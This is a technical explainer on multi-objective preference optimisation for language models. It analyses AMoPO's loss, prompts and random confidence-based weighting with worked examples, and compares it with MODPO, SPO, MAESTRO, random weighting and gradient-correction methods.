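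*SPO* (2024) trains on one dimension after another, using implicit rewards instead of reward models. In any sequential method, a later stage can undo an earlier one. SPO's baselines included plain DPO repeated for each dimension and DPO on the pooled data. The experiments used Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The experiment with more than two dimensions used HelpSteer2, the dataset Liu and colleagues later used to train AMoPO.

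| Method | Reward models | Reference model | Training runs | How to change the trade-off later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MODPO | All dimensions but one | Yes | One per set of weights | Train again |
| DPO loss weighting | None | Yes | One per set of weights | Train again |
| Rewarded soups | One per dimension | Usual with PPO | One per dimension | Change the proportions |
| Controllable preference optimisation | None | Yes, in the DPO stage | One, in two stages | Change the scores in the prompt |
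| SPO | None | Yes | One per dimension, in sequence | Train again |
| AMoPO | None | No | One | Not tested |

### AMoPO's scores and prompts

AMoPO combines losses, as DPO loss weighting does, but it replaces DPO's loss with SimPO's and gives each dimension its own prompt.

The training data need a score for every answer on every dimension. Liu and colleagues used helpfulness, correctness and instruction following, each scored from 0 to 4. Their description of the experiments says the first two scores came from human raters in HelpSteer2 and the third from GPT-4o, but their diagram of the method shows GPT-4 providing all three.

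Two of the three dimensions, instruction following and helpfulness, are so similar that few answers would do well on one and badly on the other. Under the scoring instructions in the paper's appendix, an answer earns the top mark for instruction following if it meets all the task's requirements, and for helpfulness if it is completely aligned with the spirit of the request.

The diagram's example question is how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". One answer spells out the word and counts three. The other gives two, with no working. Both answers score 4 for instruction following, but for helpfulness and correctness the first scores 4 and the second scores 2.

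A template then turns the question $x$ and a score $d_k$ into a new prompt, $x_k^*=f(x,d_k)$. The helpfulness prompt describes the policy as an expert and contains instructions to focus on helpfulness and give an answer that would earn a certain score under the criteria. The correctness and instruction-following prompts have the same form.

### The loss, step by step

Under each prompt, AMoPO computes the same margin as SimPO. With $a_k(y)$ for an answer's average log-probability per token under prompt $k$, it is

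$$m_k=\beta\,\big[a_k(y_w)-a_k(y_l)\big],\qquad a_k(y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x_k^*)$$

It passes each margin through the log-sigmoid and adds the results with weights $\alpha_k$, which are positive and sum to 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AMoPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k\log\sigma(m_k)\Big]$$

Here $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ must mean the sum of the token log-probabilities. Liu and colleagues define it earlier in the paper as an average, but then the loss would divide by length twice and the margins would almost vanish. The earlier definition is presumably a notation error, since SimPO divides by length only once.

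The table shows the calculation for one pair of answers, with invented numbers and $\beta=0.8$, the value Liu and colleagues used. The answers are the same in every row, but their probabilities differ because the prompts differ.

| Prompt | Winner's lead per token | Margin | Loss | Gradient factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.654 | 0.48 |
| Correctness | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.598 | 0.45 |
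| Instruction following | −0.05 | −0.04 | 0.713 | 0.51 |

With equal weights the loss is the mean, 0.655. With weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 it would be 0.678, because the largest weight falls on the dimension where the policy ranks the pair wrongly.

The gradient factor is SimPO's $s$, which sets how strongly a training step acts on the pair. It barely differs between the three prompts, so the loss alone gives a lagging dimension little extra weight when margins are this small. With $\beta=2.5$, the top of the range that Meng and colleagues recommend for SimPO, the factors would be 0.44, 0.35 and 0.53.

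Liu and colleagues also set out the procedure as an algorithm:

1. Draw a batch of pairs with their scores.
2. For each dimension, build the prompts and run the policy on both answers to get the probability of every token.
3. Use those token probabilities to draw a provisional weight for the dimension at random, and compute $\log\sigma(m_k)$.
4. After the last dimension, rescale the weights so that they sum to 1.
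5. Multiply each $\log\sigma(m_k)$ by its weight, add the products, and move the policy's parameters in the direction that increases the total.

The last step increases the total because the algorithm leaves out the minus sign in the loss. The algorithm also draws only one batch per epoch, which would mean two or three updates in all of training, so an inner loop over the data must be missing.

### Is it a Bradley-Terry model?

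Liu and colleagues derive the loss from what they call a multi-objective Bradley-Terry model. They write the preference for $y_w$ over $y_l$ as $\sum_k\alpha_k\log\sigma(m_k)$. This sum can't be a probability because it is always negative (−0.655 in the example). With one dimension, it becomes the logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability, although they write that it becomes the Bradley-Terry model itself.

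Taking the exponential gives a positive number, $\prod_k\sigma(m_k)^{\alpha_k}$, but this isn't a preference probability because the values for the two possible outcomes need not sum to 1. Suppose one dimension gives the first answer a 90% chance of winning and another gives it 10%, with weights of 1/2 each. The formula then gives $\sqrt{0.9\times0.1}=0.3$ for the first answer beating the second and also 0.3 for the second beating the first, for a total of only 0.6.

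Dividing by the total of the two orders repairs this. Because $\sigma(m)/\sigma(-m)=e^{m}$, the result is simple:

$$\frac{\prod_k\sigma(m_k)^{\alpha_k}}{\prod_k\sigma(m_k)^{\alpha_k}+\prod_k\sigma(-m_k)^{\alpha_k}}=\sigma\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k m_k\Big)$$

The repaired model is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model applied to the weighted average of the margins. Its loss would be $-\log\sigma\big(\sum_k\alpha_k m_k\big)$, which combines the dimensions inside the sigmoid, as MODPO does, whereas AMoPO combines them outside it.

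The repair hardly matters in the worked example, where the average margin is 0.08 and the repaired loss is 0.654 instead of 0.655. It matters when the margins are far apart. With margins of +2 and −2 and equal weights, the average margin is zero, so the repaired loss acts on both dimensions with a factor of 0.5. AMoPO's printed loss acts on the leading dimension with a factor of 0.12 and on the lagging one with a factor of 0.88. The printed loss is arguably better for balancing dimensions than the one its derivation should have produced, because a large lead on one dimension can't make up for a deficit on another.

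The printed loss also makes sense on its own as a weighted sum of log-likelihoods. It treats the preference judgment on each dimension as a separate observation and gives some observations more weight than others, so each dimension needs its own judgment.

### One winner for every dimension

In the printed loss, the winner $y_w$ and the loser $y_l$ have no index $k$, so they are the same for every dimension. Only the prompt and the weight change. The algorithm likewise starts from pairs whose winner is already decided, then loops over the scores.

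In the strawberry example, the answers tie on instruction following, yet the instruction-following term would still raise the probability of the first answer and lower that of the second. A term would also favour the overall winner on a reversed pair. For example, if brevity were a dimension and the dataset marked the long wine-stain answer as the overall winner, the brevity term would favour the long answer. Under DPO loss weighting, the brevity term would favour the short answer, because each dimension has its own pairs.

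If the policy ignored the added text in the prompts, all the margins would be equal. Because the weights sum to 1, the loss would then be the same as SimPO's without a target margin, whatever the weights were. Any information about separate dimensions therefore has to come from the prompts, and only the scores written in them can show where the dimensions disagree.

How well the scores can carry a disagreement depends on a detail that the paper leaves unclear. Suppose the long answer scores 1 for brevity and the short one scores 4. There are three ways to write the brevity prompt:

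- Both answers get a prompt that asks for a 1. Preferring the long answer is then correct, and the policy learns what a long-winded answer looks like.
- Both get a prompt that asks for a 4. The policy then learns to be long-winded when asked to be brief.
- Each answer gets a prompt with its own score. Training raises the probability of the long answer when the prompt asks for a 1, which is right, but lowers that of the short answer when the prompt asks for a 4, which is wrong.

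The equation has a single prompt for both answers, which fits either of the first two, but the diagram shows a separate prompt for each answer, which fits the third. Separate prompts cause another problem, because the margin would then compare probabilities under different prompts. The policy could widen the margin without telling good answers from bad ones, by becoming more confident in general whenever the prompt contains a high score and less confident whenever it contains a low one.

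Liu and colleagues do not explain how they chose the winner when the scores favored different answers. Their released code may choose a separate winner for each dimension, although the formula does not. During training, the margins for helpfulness, correctness and instruction following rose together, which they interpret as a sign that the dimensions may reinforce each other. But the margins would also tend to rise together if the same answer were the winner on every dimension.

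Using the same winner for helpfulness, correctness and instruction following may do little harm, because these three dimensions usually favour the same answer. It would matter much more for helpfulness and brevity, or for helpfulness and harmlessness.

### The missing target margin and the test prompt

The paper's table of settings lists $\gamma=2.0$ for AMoPO, but neither the loss nor the algorithm contains a $\gamma$. The table doesn't establish whether AMoPO uses $\gamma$, because its formula for SimPO also omits the term, which SimPO certainly has.

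Subtracting 2.0 from each margin in the worked example raises the mean loss from 0.655 to 2.057 and the gradient factors from about 0.5 to about 0.87. A factor would return to 0.5 only if the winner led by 2.5 per token, which would make its typical token about twelve times as probable as the loser's. SimPO's win rate depended on the size of its target, so reproducing AMoPO would require knowing which version produced the published scores.

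It is also unclear which prompt the trained model received during testing. A user's question has no score attached, so a developer must either send it unchanged or add one of the training templates. The diagram includes three single-dimension prompts and a fourth that asks for an answer integrating all the dimensions and shows no score. The fourth would be the natural choice, but Liu and colleagues don't state that they used it.

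This fourth prompt may also have its own term in the loss. Liu and colleagues compare AMoPO's weights with fixed weights of 1:1:1:1, although there are only three dimensions. If it does have its own term, $K$ counts prompts rather than dimensions, and a quarter of the fixed-weight loss comes from a prompt about overall quality.

Asking a model to be helpful, correct and attentive to instructions can improve its answers without any training. If the test prompt included such a request for AMoPO's model but not for the models it was compared with, part of AMoPO's lead could come from the prompt.

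Prompts that name a dimension and a score might also let users steer the model, as controllable preference optimisation does. *One Model for All* (2026), a later paper on models that users can steer after one training run, distinguishes controllability, where a model changes its behaviour when a user states different preferences, from alignment, where a model is trained towards one fixed preference. Liu and colleagues tested only alignment. They report no experiment in which they asked one trained model for different scores and checked whether its answers changed.

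### What AMoPO costs

AMoPO keeps one model in memory. Liu and colleagues trained at 32-bit precision on 32 A100 GPUs with 80 GB each. By the figures given earlier, a model of 8 billion parameters takes about 120 GiB at this precision even without a reference model, so training still needs more than one of these GPUs.

AMoPO needs more computation per pair than SimPO or DPO. Counting a forward pass over one answer as one unit and a backward pass as two, SimPO needs 6 units for the two answers in a pair. DPO needs 8, because the reference model also makes a forward pass over each answer. AMoPO runs both answers under every prompt, which takes 18 units with three prompts and 24 with four. That is 2.25 to 3 times as much as DPO, not counting the extra text in the longer prompts. DPO loss weighting avoids the increase when all its dimensions have preference labels for the same pairs, because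 the prompt is the same for each dimension and one pass over each answer is enough for all of them.

Liu and colleagues describe AMoPO as lightweight and note that, unlike MODPO, it has no additional training stage. Both descriptions are fair in terms of the number of models and stages, but the paper gives no training times. For a single set of weights, MODPO should be faster per pair once a developer has the reward scores. AMoPO's computational advantage is clearer over methods that need several runs, such as rewarded soups.

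AMoPO still needs a score for every answer in the training set on every dimension, from people or a judge model. A reward model also needs labelled data, but once trained it can score any number of new answers, and developers can often download one. For their MODPO baseline, Liu and colleagues used ArmoRM, a public reward model whose training data included HelpSteer2. To add a dimension to AMoPO, a developer has to score the whole dataset on it.

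## How does adaptive weighting decide how much each dimension counts?

AMoPO's loss is a weighted sum with one term per dimension. The weights are computed from the policy's token probabilities, so neither a reward model nor a user has to set them. Liu and colleagues argue that fixed weights miss trade-offs between dimensions, and they intend their rule to favour the dimensions on which the policy is more confident. The rule does this only weakly, and with plausible numbers, a random draw it includes affects the weights more than confidence does.

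### From token probabilities to weights

Under each dimension's prompt, the policy gives a probability to every token of both answers. AMoPO pools these probabilities and takes their mean and variance. If the pool has $T$ tokens and $p_{k,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ under prompt $k$, then

$$\mu_k=\frac{p_{k,1}+\dots+p_{k,T}}{T},\qquad \sigma_k^2=\frac{(p_{k,1}-\mu_k)^2+\dots+(p_{k,T}-\mu_k)^2}{T}$$

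AMoPO then draws one number $z_k$ per dimension from a Gaussian (normal) distribution with that mean and variance. The softmax function turns the numbers into positive weights that sum to 1:

$$z_k\sim\mathcal{N}(\mu_k,\sigma_k^2),\qquad \alpha_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j}e^{z_j}}$$

The table works this through with invented values, not figures from the paper. The standard deviation is 0.30 for every dimension.

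| Dimension | Mean probability | Weight without a draw | One possible draw | Weight with that draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.70 | 0.350 | 0.40 | 0.253 |
| Correctness | 0.65 | 0.333 | 0.95 | 0.438 |
| Instruction following | 0.60 | 0.317 | 0.60 | 0.309 |

Without the random draw, confidence barely moves the weights from one third each. The draw here gives helpfulness the lowest weight even though it has the highest confidence. This is not an unusual draw, since the first two numbers are each one standard deviation from their means. Over many draws, each weight has a standard deviation of about 0.08, while the average weights of the most and least confident dimensions differ by only 0.033. Helpfulness gets the largest weight about 40% of the time, compared with 33% if all three means were equal.

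Confidence has so little effect because softmax compresses small differences. A mean probability always lies between 0 and 1, so with three dimensions each weight must lie between $1/(1+2e)\approx0.155$ and $e/(e+2)\approx0.576$. Reaching either limit would require means of exactly 0 and 1, which real text won't produce. Dividing the means by a small constant before the softmax would spread the weights out (a constant of 0.1 gives 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19), but dividing the draws by the same constant would magnify the noise just as much.

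The draws themselves can fall outside these limits. With a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.30, about 16% of draws are above 1, the maximum for a probability. Softmax accepts any number, so the calculation still works, but the Gaussian serves as a source of noise rather than a description of token probabilities. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the Gaussian assumption may not suit every kind of preference dimension.

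The effect of the noise on training also depends on how often AMoPO draws new weights. The published algorithm draws one weight per dimension for a whole batch, so the weights would swing from one update to the next. But in the training set-up, each of 32 GPUs processed one pair at a time, and each update combined two rounds, or 64 pairs. If each GPU drew its own weights for each pair, most of the noise would cancel within an update, and the average weights would vary by only about 0.01. Training would then be very close to training with the nearly equal weights in the "without a draw" column.

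### What the confidence measures

AMoPO pools the tokens of the winning and losing answers before taking the mean probability, so a high mean doesn't show that the policy has learned a dimension well. That would require comparing the winner's probability with the loser's. If the two answers are equally long and the winner's tokens average 0.80 and the loser's 0.50, the pooled mean is 0.65. It is still 0.65 if the averages are swapped and the policy prefers the wrong answer. Successful training can raise the winner's average and lower the loser's without changing the pooled mean.

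Pooling also brings back the length effect that SimPO removes from the margin by averaging. If the losing answer has 300 tokens and the winning answer has 100, three quarters of the tokens used to compute "confidence" come from the answer the policy should be moving away from.

The two answers are also the same for every dimension, so any difference between the means must come from the prompt's wording or the score written in it. Because the policy predicts most tokens largely from the words just before them, the real means may be even closer together than in the example. A prompt that makes fluent text in general slightly more predictable would get slightly more weight, whatever its dimension.

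If confidence did track learning, giving more weight to confident dimensions would work against balance, because the dimension already ahead would get the most training. In Liu and colleagues' run, instruction following had the smallest margin at the start, so a rule aimed at balance would have given it extra weight.

The weights depend on the policy's parameters, so a developer must also decide whether to treat them as constants when computing the gradient. If they aren't treated as constants, the policy can lower its total loss by becoming less confident under the prompt with the highest loss, which moves weight to the easier dimensions without improving any answer. Liu and colleagues do not say which option they chose.

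### Would random weights do as well?

The noise in AMoPO's weights may be useful in itself. In *Reasonable Effectiveness of Random Weighting*, Lin, Ye and colleagues (2021) tested purely random weights in multi-task learning, where one model learns several tasks together, each with its own loss. At every training step, they drew a number for each task from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then applied softmax to get the weights. All tasks get the same weight on average, so their random loss weighting amounts to equal weighting plus noise.

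On NYUv2, a set of indoor images with three tasks (labelling regions, estimating depth and estimating the orientation of surfaces), random weights improved results by an average of 1.04% over fixed equal weights. Four rules researchers had designed for setting loss weights improved them by 0.35% to 0.76%. On a test of recognising paraphrases in four languages, random weights averaged 90.25% accuracy, compared with 90.00% for equal weights and 90.18% for the best designed rule. In labelling parts of speech, random weights scored 90.90 and equal weights scored 90.53, though one designed rule reached 90.98.

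Lin and colleagues attribute the gains to the extra randomness, which they argue helps training escape narrow low points of the loss that generalise poorly. The gains are small, and none of these experiments trained a chat model on preferences. Their point about baselines still applies to preference training. They consider equal weighting too weak a comparison and propose that a new weighting rule should have to beat random weights.

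AMoPO also draws from a Gaussian and applies softmax, but it takes the Gaussian's mean and spread from token probabilities. Its rule therefore differs from fixed equal weights in two ways, and including or omitting each difference gives four possible versions.

| | No random draw | Random draw |
|---|---|---|
| **Same mean for every dimension** | Fixed equal weights | Random weights |
| **Mean set by the policy's confidence** | Confidence weights without noise | AMoPO |

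Liu and colleagues report results only for fixed equal weights and for AMoPO, which did better on most benchmarks. AMoPO both adapts the weights to confidence and adds noise, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

Training with random weights of the same spread would show whether the gain comes from noise or from weights that follow confidence. A closer control would be to compute AMoPO's weights as usual, then shuffle them among the dimensions before each update. The weights would vary exactly as much as before but would no longer follow confidence. If the shuffled version scored as well as the original over several runs, noise would be enough to explain the gain.

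### Weights that users choose

Most of the older methods, such as MODPO and rewarded soups, have a person choose the weights. The argument for this is that how much helpfulness to give up for brevity depends on what people want, which no statistic from a training run can measure.

People may not know what weights they want, and a poor choice can make the model's answer worse. *Preference Orchestrator* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone asking for advice on a sensitive political topic, who would have to state how to balance honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness.

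In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) adjust the size of the rewards during training but keep the ratio between dimensions that the user set. The adjustment depends on the hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible scores a set of models dominates. Among the four made-up models scored on helpfulness and brevity earlier, A, B and C together cover an area of 41, measured from zero on both dimensions. Model D adds nothing to this area, but a new model with 6 on both dimensions would add 7. Lu and colleagues multiply all rewards by 0.5 when the latest version of the policy adds nothing to the hypervolume, and by up to 2 when it adds a lot.

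Results were mixed when Qwen3-8B was trained with the REINFORCE algorithm on mathematics problems for accuracy, short answers and clear reasoning. With weights that favoured accuracy, all three improved slightly, and accuracy rose from 78.9% to 80.5%. With equal weights, the answers got shorter but accuracy fell from 79.8% to 78.8%.

*MATO* (2026) optimises the weights while the model is writing its answer, with no further training. It uses a fixed prompt stating the user's initial weights as an anchor. It gets its reward signals by running the language model itself under a separate prompt for each objective, much as AMoPO gets its implicit rewards.

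### More weight for the dimension that lags

Another family of rules does roughly the opposite of what Liu and colleagues intend, giving more weight to whatever the policy has learned least. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply this to DPO. Their main concern is groups of people with different preferences, but they note that the groups can also be topics, such as helpfulness and harmfulness. They minimise the loss of the worst-off group rather than the average. In a simplified form, with groups of equal size, each step updates the weights by

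$$\alpha_k\leftarrow\frac{\alpha_k\,e^{\eta\mathcal{L}_k}}{\sum_j\alpha_j\,e^{\eta\mathcal{L}_j}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_k$ is the current loss of group $k$ and $\eta$ sets how fast the weights move.

Each weight thus reflects all of a group's past losses, whereas AMoPO starts over with every draw. A small but persistent gap between losses can therefore produce a large gap between weights. In the worked example of AMoPO's loss, the losses were 0.654 for helpfulness, 0.598 for correctness and 0.713 for instruction following. If those losses stayed the same for 100 steps with $\eta=0.1$, equal starting weights would become 0.30, 0.17 and 0.53. In practice, the extra weight should lower the highest loss, which slows the shift.

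Ramesh and colleagues tested their method on survey data about opinions in different countries, where it improved results for the worst-off groups and narrowed the gaps between groups. The method uses no reward model but keeps DPO's reference model. They warn that focusing on the worst case may lower average performance.

A high loss can also mean that the labels are noisy. Suppose 73% of raters agree about which answer is more helpful and 98% agree about which is more correct. Even a policy that predicted these percentages perfectly would have an average loss of 0.58 on helpfulness and 0.10 on correctness. The rule would keep moving weight to helpfulness, even though the policy had nothing left to learn there. Lin and colleagues' results are another reason for some caution about this rule. On NYUv2, random weights beat four designed rules, all of which favour harder tasks in one way or another.

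Looking at progress instead of the size of the loss avoids part of this problem. A second method from Lu and colleagues looks at the gradient of each objective. It multiplies an objective's weight by $e^{\eta I_i/\mu}$ and rescales, where $\mu$ is a constant that damps the changes and

$$I_i=\Big\langle\nabla J_i,\;\sum_k\nabla J_k\Big\rangle=\|\nabla J_i\|^2+\sum_{k\neq i}\langle\nabla J_i,\nabla J_k\rangle$$

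Here $J_i$ is the expected reward on objective $i$. The first part is large when the policy can still improve quickly on that objective, and the second is large when improving it also improves the others. Suppose the gradients are (2, 1) for accuracy, (1, 1) for clarity and (−0.5, 0.5) for brevity. Their sum is (2.5, 2.5), and the dot product of each gradient with this sum gives $I$ values of 7.5, 5 and 0. With $\eta/\mu=0.1$, one update changes the weights from 1/3 each to 0.44, 0.35 and 0.21.

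In Lu and colleagues' experiment, the policy similarly soon learned to give short answers, and the weight on brevity fell to about 0.2, with most of the lost weight shifting to accuracy. With GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, the resulting models averaged 83.6% accuracy and 650 tokens per answer, compared with 83.0% and 861 tokens for models trained with equal weights. When they tried two other 8-billion-parameter models, however, shorter answers consistently meant lower accuracy, and their methods helped little.

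That experiment used no reward model because simple rules could score the answers. Lu and colleagues also left out the penalty for moving away from a reference model. Few dimensions in preference data are as easy to score as those answers were, and no short program can measure helpfulness, for example.

*SAW* (2026) starts from a related observation, that the policy learns some dimensions sooner than others and that a dimension close to its limit then contributes mostly noise. It sets each dimension's weight using the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of that dimension's rewards in the current batch. If one dimension's rewards average 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.1, its coefficient is 0.11. If another's average 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.3, its coefficient is 0.75, so it gets more weight. Like AMoPO, *SAW* uses only a mean and a spread, but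 it takes them from reward scores, which carry some information about the quality of the answers.

### Weights that depend on the prompt

A question about drug doses and a request for a limerick probably call for different weights. *Preference Orchestrator* trains a small additional network, called an adapter, to predict suitable weights from the prompt. Its training targets come from a preference dataset. One reward model per dimension scores the preferred answer to each prompt, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. This assumes that raters preferred the answer because it balanced the dimensions well for that prompt. If the preferred answer to a technical question scores 2 for accuracy and 1 for creativity, the target weights are 0.73 and 0.27.

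These targets have two problems. Adding 1 to every creativity score would leave that reward model's preference predictions unchanged but would change the target weights to 0.50 and 0.50, so the weights depend partly on where each reward model's scores happen to be centered. The targets also ignore the losing answer's scores, even though an accuracy score of 2 doesn't explain why the winner won if the loser also scored 2.

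The adapter can supply weights during training, or when the model answers if users don't want to choose the weights themselves. The best prompt-dependent rule can't be worse than fixed weights, because it could assign the same weights to every prompt. Whether the adapter comes close to that rule depends on how good the targets are.

### An adversary that chooses the weights

When a method puts the user's weights in the prompt, one model has to serve every combination of weights, so the developer must choose which combinations to train on. Earlier methods of this kind sampled them from a fixed distribution. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) let the distribution shift during training towards the weights that the policy currently handles worst.

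In the MAESTRO method, a prompt might begin "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates sets of positive numbers that sum to 1. With two objectives, the distribution has two parameters. Setting both to 0.5 produces mostly lopsided weights, setting both to 1 makes all combinations equally likely, and setting both to 5 produces mostly even weights.

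Training alternates between two updates. In the first, the policy answers eight prompts, each with its own weights, and reward models score the answers on every objective. MAESTRO converts the scores into approximate ranks within the batch, so that no objective dominates just because its scores are larger. It then shifts the Dirichlet parameters towards weights whose answers rank low on the objectives those weights emphasise. In the second update, the policy trains with PPO on 64 prompts, using weights drawn from the updated Dirichlet distribution.

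The adversary picks a distribution over sets of weights rather than the single worst set because the worst set can change abruptly from one step to the next. Training on one set at a time would also improve the policy only for that set.

Lee and colleagues compared MAESTRO with three fixed distributions of weights, training Llama 2 7B on a dataset of assistant conversations. The distribution that gave mostly even weights was the best of the three for harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst for humour and helpfulness. MAESTRO matched or beat all three on both pairs. This test of adaptation is better designed than the one for AMoPO because the fixed distributions also draw weights at random, so randomness alone can't explain the difference.

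On another dataset, MAESTRO took about 9 GPU-hours, compared with 18.5 for rewarded soups and 102 for training a separate policy for each of eleven sets of weights. But MAESTRO needs a reward model for each objective and new answers from the policy throughout training, while AMoPO needs neither.

Random weights also have a clearer purpose in MAESTRO than in AMoPO. MAESTRO includes the weights in the prompt, so its policy can learn to answer differently when they change. AMoPO's prompts contain a dimension and a score but not the weights, so its policy can't learn to answer differently when correctness counts for 0.44 in one update and 0.25 in the next. Over training, it learns a single compromise, close to the one that the average weights would give.

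### Which rules work without a reward model

| Rule | What gets more weight | Reward model needed? |
|---|---|---|
| User-chosen weights | Whatever the user values | Not with DPO loss weighting; yes with MODPO or rewarded soups |
| AMoPO | Prompts under which both answers are more probable, plus noise | No |
| Random loss weighting (Lin and colleagues) | Nothing, on average | No |
| Worst group first (Ramesh and colleagues) | Dimensions with higher past losses | No, but it keeps a reference model |
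| Gradient-based weights (Lu and colleagues) | Objectives that can still improve and that help the others | No, if a program can score the answers |
| *SAW* | Dimensions whose rewards still vary | Needs reward scores from some source |
| *Preference Orchestrator* | Dimensions on which winning answers to similar prompts score high | Yes, one per dimension |
| MAESTRO (Lee and colleagues) | Sets of weights that the policy serves worst | Yes, one per objective |

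Liu and colleagues describe their weighting rule as modular and interchangeable, and some of these alternatives would fit into AMoPO easily. Random weights need no information. The worst-group rule needs only the loss on each dimension, which AMoPO already computes, and it wouldn't need a reference model, because AMoPO's losses don't use one. Gradient-based weights would take more computation because they need a separate gradient for each dimension, although Lu and colleagues reduce the computation by using only the middle layers of the network.

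Any such rule would have limited effect in AMoPO as published, because every dimension's term favours the same winning answer. Changing the weights matters most when the dimensions favour different answers. Even well-chosen weights may then produce a training step that improves one dimension at the expense of another, so some methods also correct the combined gradient.

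## What can training do when two dimensions disagree?

The two wine-stain answers form a reversed pair because the long one is preferred for helpfulness and the short one for brevity. If a single policy uses the same prompt for both dimensions, both losses depend on the same margin $z$, the long answer's implicit reward minus the short one's. The helpfulness loss is $-\log\sigma(z)$ and the brevity loss is $-\log\sigma(-z)$. Raising $z$ lowers the first and raises the second, so no training step can lower both on this pair.

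### What a weighted sum does with a reversed pair

With weights $w_1$ for helpfulness and $w_2$ for brevity that add up to one, the loss and its slope are

$$\mathcal{L}(z)=-w_1\log\sigma(z)-w_2\log\sigma(-z),\qquad \frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dz}=\sigma(z)-w_1$$

The slope of the loss is zero when $\sigma(z)=w_1$, which means the margin is $z=\log(w_1/w_2)$. Equal weights give a margin of zero, so the implicit reward is the same for both answers. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give a margin of 1.39. The loss there is 0.50, its minimum for those weights, whereas the loss on a pair where both dimensions agree can approach zero.

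Training would reach the same margin if helpfulness were the only dimension and 80% of raters preferred the long answer. In a weighted sum, disagreement between dimensions therefore has the same effect as disagreement between raters, and each dimension's weight corresponds to the share of raters who prefer the answer it favors.

Training on the pair only changes how probable the long answer is relative to the short one. It doesn't teach the policy to write an answer of medium length, because the pair doesn't contain one. In DPO with $\beta=0.1$, a margin of 1.39 multiplies the long-to-short probability ratio by about a million compared with the reference model.

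### Where gains on both dimensions can come from

Most datasets also contain pairs on which the dimensions agree. Chen and colleagues, who developed RACO, trained on 92,858 pairs of summaries labelled for quality and conciseness. The two labels favoured opposite summaries in 60% of the pairs. In the other 40%, the better summary was also the shorter one, so widening the margin between it and the other summary lowers both losses.

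If the policy treats several reversed pairs unevenly, it can also have room to improve on both dimensions. When two such pairs have margins of 0 and 2 in favour of the more helpful answer, the average helpfulness loss is 0.41 and the average brevity loss is 1.41. Setting both margins to 1 lowers these averages to 0.31 and 1.31.

A third option is to use a separate prompt for each dimension. The policy then has two margins instead of one, and it can learn to prefer the long answer under the helpfulness prompt and the short answer under the brevity prompt. This requires a separate winner for each prompt, which AMoPO's printed loss doesn't have. It also doesn't specify what the policy should do when a user asks for neither.

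A weighted sum can produce the first two kinds of gain on its own if the policy can set the margin on each pair independently. Any positive weights widen the margins on agreeing pairs and bring every reversed pair to the same margin, $\log(w_1/w_2)$. Real policies can't set margins independently, because all pairs share the same parameters and an update that improves one pair can worsen another.

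### Which trade-offs a weighted sum can miss

In the earlier example of four made-up models scored on helpfulness and brevity, no weights selected B, the even compromise, although it was on the Pareto front. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) states that, in general, weighted sums find only the convex part of a front. If the front bends inwards, no weights make a point in the hollow score best.

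Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, found such hollows in simple linear networks, where all the tasks share a hidden layer and each has its own output. With three tasks and a single hidden unit, the tasks compete for that unit. The achievable results form several curved surfaces, and no choice of weights reaches the point that serves all three tasks evenly, because it lies in a valley where surfaces meet. But if the hidden layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, every task can reach its best loss at once, whatever the weights. Hu and colleagues say the same holds for nonlinear networks that are wide enough.

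Extra capacity can't help with a reversed pair in that way. Hu and colleagues' tasks have separate outputs, while a reversed pair under one prompt requires opposite rankings of the same two answers, so no number of parameters can make both losses zero.

Training can still remove the hollow in the front. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) give a theorem in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* that if every loss is convex, every point on the front can be reached with some choice of weights. The preference loss $-\log\sigma$ is convex in the margin, so weighted sums could trace the whole front for a policy flexible enough to set all its margins freely. Any hollow must therefore come from the limits of the network or from stopping training early.

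That argument is about losses, though, and a front with no hollow in the losses can still have one in the scores that a judge model gives to finished answers. A developer who wants a point like B can use a constraint instead of weights. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) develops the approach mentioned earlier of maximising one dimension while keeping the others above a threshold. If brevity has to score at least 5, B is the most helpful of the four models.

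### Correcting the gradient

Other methods keep all the losses but change the direction of each training step. Two gradients conflict when their dot product is negative, which means that a small step down one gradient raises the other loss.

Suppose a policy has only two parameters, with a helpfulness gradient of (2, 0) and a brevity gradient of (−1, 1). The dot product of these gradients is −2. With weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on brevity, the weighted gradient is (1.4, 0.2). When the parameters move against the weighted gradient, each dimension's loss falls at a rate given by the dot product of its own gradient and the weighted gradient.

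| Method | Direction used | Fall in helpfulness loss | Fall in brevity loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 80/20 | (1.4, 0.2) | 2.8 | −1.2 (a rise) |
| Multiple-gradient descent | (0.2, 0.6) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| PCGrad | (0.5, 1.0) | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| CAGrad, $c=0.4$ | (1.0, 0.6) | 2.0 | −0.4 (a rise) |
| CAGrad, $c=0.8$ | (0.6, 1.0) | 1.2 | 0.4 |

Multiple-gradient descent uses the shortest weighted average of the gradients. If that average has length zero, the policy is at a Pareto-critical point and training stops. Otherwise a small step lowers every loss. In the example, the shortest average is 40% helpfulness and 60% brevity, and both losses fall at the same rate. The method does not use the user's weights. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to aligning language models and adds a variant that takes the user's preferences into account.

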